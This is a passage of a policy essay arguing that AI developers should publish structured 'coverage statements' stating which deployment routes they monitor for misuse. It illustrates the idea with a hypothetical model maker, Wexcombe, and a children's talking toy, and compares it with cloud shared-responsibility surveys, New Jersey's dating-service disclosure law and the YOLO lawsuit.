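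Surveys suggest that many customers remain confused despite these published divisions. Oracle and KPMG's *Demystifying the Cloud Shared Responsibility Security Model* (2020) reports that 96% of respondents were very or fairly familiar with the term, but only 8% said they fully understood the model for every type of cloud service, down from 18% a year earlier. Nearly half said that confusion about the model had led to data loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Security Pros Still Don’t Get Shared Responsibility* describes a poll of 700 security professionals by the security company Centrify. About 60% wrongly believed that their cloud provider secured "privileged access", meaning accounts with administrators' powers.

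In a later, smaller survey, only 49% of 131 professionals were familiar with the shared responsibility model. IT Brew's *More than half of IT professionals aren’t familiar with the shared responsibility* (2024) quotes a director at the company that commissioned the survey, who thought people might know the idea without knowing its name.

Companies that sell cloud or security products sponsored all three surveys, and "fully understand" is a demanding standard. None compared customers who had seen a clear table with customers who hadn't, so the surveys can't show whether the tables helped. Oracle and KPMG did find that nearly half of the companies had needed extra resources to keep track of the differences between cloud providers' versions. Toymakers will have the same problem if every AI developer invents its own categories.

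A setting that software enforces may prevent more mistakes than a table people must remember. On Bedrock, an account can forbid the storage of its text, and if the toymaker's software then calls a model that requires storage, Bedrock refuses the request, as AWS explains. An engineer can also query a model to see which settings it accepts and which one currently applies. Wexcombe could publish its coverage in a form that software can query, so that the toymaker's software could check it every morning and raise an alarm if human review had stopped.

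Customers still need notice when the rules behind a setting change. Securosis, a security research firm, complained in June 2026 that AWS had introduced its new storage setting without warning. AWS also hadn't explained how customers would learn that the policy for a model they were already using had changed. Neither AWS nor Securosis gives figures on whether the settings prevent mistakes.

Dating services offer a precedent that consumers see. New Jersey's *Internet Dating Safety Act*, approved in January 2008, requires a service that doesn't check its members' criminal records to tell New Jersey members so in bold capitals of at least 12-point type, in at least two places, such as its sign-up pages and members' profiles. A service that checks everybody has to say so only on the sign-up pages, and must warn that the checks are not foolproof and may give members "a false sense of security".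 The legislature therefore made a missing check more prominent than a completed one, whereas AI developers usually give more prominence to the checks they do. Illinois passed a law on dating services' background checks in 2012 and Connecticut did in 2022, according to CDIA, a trade association for consumer-data companies.

New Jersey has enforced its law against Bumble, which agreed to pay $315,000 to settle allegations about two of its apps (New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs, 2024). One of them, Badoo, had disclosed nothing about background checks. On the other, Bumble had claimed less protection than it provided, because it said it did no checks but had compared some members with sex-offender registries after complaints or press reports.

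The Act requires one main disclosure from services that check nobody and another from services that check everybody, but Bumble checked only some people. Most AI developers also monitor only partially, so a yes or no about monitoring isn't enough. The settlement required Bumble to describe its methods, how often it updated its information and which crimes disqualified a member. Bumble also had to notify existing members by email and in the app.

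The settlement is evidence that a state can enforce such a law, though the investigation began 12 years after the law was approved. The Division did not report whether members understood the disclosures or became safer.

### The fields

A coverage statement is a public account of who monitors what on each route and what happens after a flag. Anthropic's page on its Covered Models is probably the closest an AI developer has come to publishing one. It lists the models, the date each was added and the platforms that offer them. It also describes exempt customers as a class and explains which safeguards still apply to them. But it doesn't specify who receives a flag or when Anthropic would warn anyone outside the company.

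The Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) gives a company separate points for disclosing how it enforces its rules and which channels distribute its model. A company could earn both points without disclosing which of those channels it monitors.

| Field | What the developer should state | Who most needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact names, and when coverage of each began | Engineers who might switch models to save money |
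| Route | The developer's app, its API, each cloud host, integrators' products, downloads | Anyone trying to work out whether a particular product has protection |
| What the software looks for | Types of harm, including the important ones it ignores | Integrators, which have to build filters for the rest |
| Who reviews | The company whose staff may read flagged text, and for how long | Customers with confidential data, and lawyers looking for records |
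| Who receives a flag | The developer, the host or the customer, and how much each learns | Third parties, whose safety depends on what the recipient does |
| What action may follow | Possible penalties, and any deadline for a response | Integrators, whose product might stop working |
| When outsiders get a warning | The threshold, and whom the developer would contact | Police, families and possible victims |
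| Exempt customers | Classes of customer, and the checks that still apply to them | Regulators and researchers |
| Derivatives | Which altered models have coverage, if any | Companies that fine-tune or download models |
| How to report harm | A contact that works without an account | Third parties |
| Date and change log | Start date, expiry date and earlier versions | Courts and journalists, who need to know what applied on a past date |

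The developer should name the harms its software ignores, or readers may assume that it catches those too.

Outsiders need a way to report harm, and somebody has to answer them. YOLO, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, warned users that it would ban bullies and reveal their identities. Carson Bride, a teenager who had received abusive messages through the app, died by suicide. His mother then wrote to YOLO's address for law enforcement, but the email bounced because the address didn't exist. According to the complaint, which *Estate of Bride v. YOLO Technologies, Inc* (Siler, 2024) summarises, she also wrote to customer service and received an automated message promising an answer, but never got one.

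Others may have better information about a model's derivatives than its original developer does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that developers of open models may struggle to track their models' effects and that distribution channels can help. Wexcombe could ask cloud hosts and download sites how many altered versions of its model they carry, and publish the totals beside a clear statement that it monitors none of them.

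### Wexcombe's statement

Suppose Wexcombe's current models are Heron 4.1 and Heron 4.2. Its statement could begin with this table.

| Route | What Wexcombe scans for | Who may read flagged text | Who receives a flag | What may follow | When Wexcombe warns outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wexcombe's app | Sexual content involving children, planned violence, help with weapons, self-harm | Wexcombe's staff | Wexcombe | A blocked reply, a warning or a closed account | It calls the police about a credible and imminent threat to someone's life |
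| Wexcombe's API | The same, except self-harm | Wexcombe's staff, for up to 30 days | Wexcombe | Questions to the customer or a suspended account | The same, but it usually knows only the customer's name |
| Cloud hosts | Nothing, because it receives monthly totals and no text | Nobody at Wexcombe, though the host's staff may | The host, if it scans | The host decides | Only after someone reports a danger to Wexcombe |
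| Integrators' products | The same as on the API or the cloud host, whichever the integrator uses | As on that route | As on that route | As on that route, and it may affect every user of the product | As on that route |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nobody at Wexcombe | Nobody at Wexcombe | Wexcombe may post a warning on the model's page | Only after someone reports a danger to Wexcombe |

The rest of the statement would apply to every route:

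- Wexcombe does not scan for other dangerous advice, such as how to light a match.
- API customers with zero data retention get automated scanning only. Nobody at Wexcombe can read their text.
- Some API customers keep their own records. Wexcombe's software scans their traffic and sends the full flag to the customer, and Wexcombe learns only the type of danger and how serious it is.
- Wexcombe scans altered versions of Heron that run on its own API. It monitors no other altered version, even one with "Heron" in its name.
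- Anyone can report harm by telephone or online, without an account. The code on a product tells Wexcombe which customer to contact. Staff reply within two working days.
- This statement took effect on 1 December 2026 and expires on 1 March 2027 unless Wexcombe renews it. Changes: on 1 December, Wexcombe added Heron 4.2. On 1 October, it began scanning its app for self-harm.

Few parents would read all this, so Wexcombe's contracts would make integrators show users a shorter notice. The toymaker would print it on the box and display it again during setup, following New Jersey's rule of two places. A bear that uses the API would carry these two sentences:

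> Wexcombe's AI model writes what this bear says. Wexcombe scans the conversations for sexual content involving children, planned violence and help with weapons, but not for other dangerous advice. You can't count on anyone to call for help. You can report problems to Wexcombe with the code WX-4471.

If the toymaker used a cloud host instead, the first sentence would read "Wexcombe's AI model writes what this bear says, but Wexcombe does not receive or scan the conversations." The toymaker could describe its own filter separately, but it would still have to keep the warning about calling for help, because a parent is likely to assume that anyone who detects an emergency will respond to it.

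With such a code, OpenAI could also have looked for the account behind the Alilo bunny without relying on the toymaker's domain.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a reseller buys access to Wexcombe's API and sells it to 300 companies, including the bear's maker, without telling Wexcombe who they are. Wexcombe scans the bear's conversations, so the API row is accurate. But its staff can't tell which product a flag came from, and suspending the reseller would cut off all 300 companies. The toymaker may not know that the model is Wexcombe's, in which case it can't show the notice.

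Wexcombe could require the reseller to pass the notice on and to attach a product code to every request. The reseller could keep its customers' names private until a flag or report made one relevant. If the reseller refused, Wexcombe should list resold access as a separate route where it scans text but can't act against individual products. Some resellers switch between several developers' models to save money. A toymaker that buys from one of these should show the notice for the least protected model its bear might use.

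Next, suppose a contractor fine-tunes Heron 4.2 on children's stories, calls the result StoryBear and runs it on a cloud host. Wexcombe's statement covers this case well, because readers can tell from both the row for cloud hosts and the line on altered models that Wexcombe isn't monitoring StoryBear.

The toymaker still has to find out whether the host is scanning for abuse. CoSAI would give the host that job, but a host's rules may not mention StoryBear. AWS's storage rules for abuse detection apply to models listed by name, and a customer can't always tell from such a list whether it covers an altered version of a listed model. The toymaker should ask the host in writing and, until it gets an answer, assume that nobody is scanning.

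In the last case, only the customer receives the flag. Suppose the toymaker keeps its own records, and Wexcombe's software finds that the bear has discussed weapons with several children. The flag goes to the email address on the toymaker's account, which belongs to an engineer who left in the spring. AWS, which also emails customers about suspected violations, warns them to keep their account's email address current and monitored.

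Wexcombe's statement is accurate in this case, but a parent who read that Wexcombe scans the conversations would expect somebody to look at the results. The statement needs another sentence, such as "If the customer does not respond to a serious flag within three days, Wexcombe suspends its access." A toymaker could still meet the deadline by replying that everything is fine. For children's products, Wexcombe could refuse this arrangement and have its own staff review the flags.

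### Objections to publishing it

The statement could soon go out of date. For example, AWS's page on data retention lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models whose conversations its staff may review, but the page on abuse detection for its European cloud lists models only up to Fable 5.1. Wexcombe can reduce this risk by generating all its pages from one file. A reader who still finds an old copy will know from the expiry date to assume that nobody is monitoring. The work of keeping the statement accurate isn't a good reason to withhold it.

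Customers may also want confidentiality. A bank might not want competitors to know that it has arranged to avoid human review. Wexcombe can meet this concern by describing classes of customer, as Anthropic does, without naming anyone. The toymaker must still disclose that its model comes from Wexcombe, which seems reasonable for a company selling a talking toy to children. If a class has only one member, such as an intelligence agency, describing the class would identify that customer, so Wexcombe would have to put it in a larger class and give less detail.

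A harder objection is that the statement shows misusers where they can avoid monitoring. Many already know, because it is common knowledge that developers can't monitor downloaded weights, and cloud hosts publish their storage rules. Wexcombe can also leave out its detection methods and the scores that trigger a flag. Suppose 1,000 people are seriously misusing the API, Wexcombe catches 20% of them, and the statement persuades 50 of the 1,000 to switch to downloaded weights. If those 50 were as likely to be caught as the others, Wexcombe would catch about ten fewer people.

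They may not be typical, because people who read such statements carefully are probably more capable than the rest. The objection also holds for temporary gaps. If Wexcombe's scanner for biological weapons breaks, announcing it the same day would help attackers much more than it would help parents. Wexcombe should tell regulators at once and add the failure to the change log once the scanner is fixed.

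The statement can protect many people even if only a few engineers at companies that deploy the model read it. Few members of the public will read it, and experience with privacy policies and supplement disclaimers suggests that some who do will misunderstand it. Suppose Heron reaches 10 million people through 2,000 products, with 5,000 users each. If 1% of those people read the statement, 100,000 of them learn what the monitoring doesn't cover. If engineers at 10% of the companies read it and add a missing filter, they protect a million people, including those who never read it. The objection that few people will read or understand the statement still applies to parents whose toymaker ignores it, because they have only the notice on the box.

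The law on undertakings favours narrow statements, but the YOLO case gives some support to the objection that specific promises invite lawsuits. Three young people and the estate of Carson Bride alleged that the company, with ten million users and at most ten staff, never carried out its threats to ban and unmask bullies. In 2024 a federal appeals court let their misrepresentation claims proceed despite section 230, because the claims rested on a promise. Goldman objected in *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos* that people could now sue over almost any disclosure on a website. Companies might still win, but usually only after more expensive litigation.

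Goldman (2026), in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up*, describes how the trial court dismissed the case against YOLO in May, even though YOLO had stopped defending itself. The court found terms such as "harassing messages" and "inappropriate usage" too vague to enforce. It also saw YOLO's statements as threats to bullies rather than promises to their victims. When it considered whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all users, it contrasted YOLO's conditional threats with a claim like "this moisturizer is oil-free".

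"We scan all API traffic for planned violence" is much closer to the claim about the moisturiser. It has no vague conditions, and Wexcombe addresses it to people who want protection, so a plaintiff could enforce it more easily than "we monitor for misuse". Wexcombe's main defence is to keep the statement true and to describe what its software does without promising that it will work. Vagueness protects a developer less against the FTC, which doesn't have to prove reliance, but a developer that worries mainly about private lawsuits still has a good reason to stay vague. Most developers probably won't publish a full statement unless large customers or legislators insist on one.

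The remaining objection is that a coverage statement rewards developers for not monitoring. A developer that scans nothing can publish a short, accurate statement and has no flags that a plaintiff could use against it. Early websites had a similar incentive. A New York court held a message board responsible for its users' posts because it had deleted some offensive ones and missed others. As Siler explains, this left websites with a "grim choice" between filtering imperfectly and not filtering at all, and Congress passed section 230 in 1996 partly to remove it. AI developers can't be sure the statute protects them in the same way.

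Disclosure can't replace a minimum standard of monitoring on the routes where a developer can see the text. Having to disclose that it monitors nothing may embarrass a developer into doing more, and a careful toymaker can buy from a competitor. But another toymaker may prefer the cheaper or more private model, and there is no evidence that New Jersey's dating services started checking members because they had to disclose that they didn't. A bill in New Jersey's 2026–2027 session would go beyond disclosure by requiring dating services to check criminal records when members request and consent to it, according to LegiPlex's *Senate Bill S1040*.
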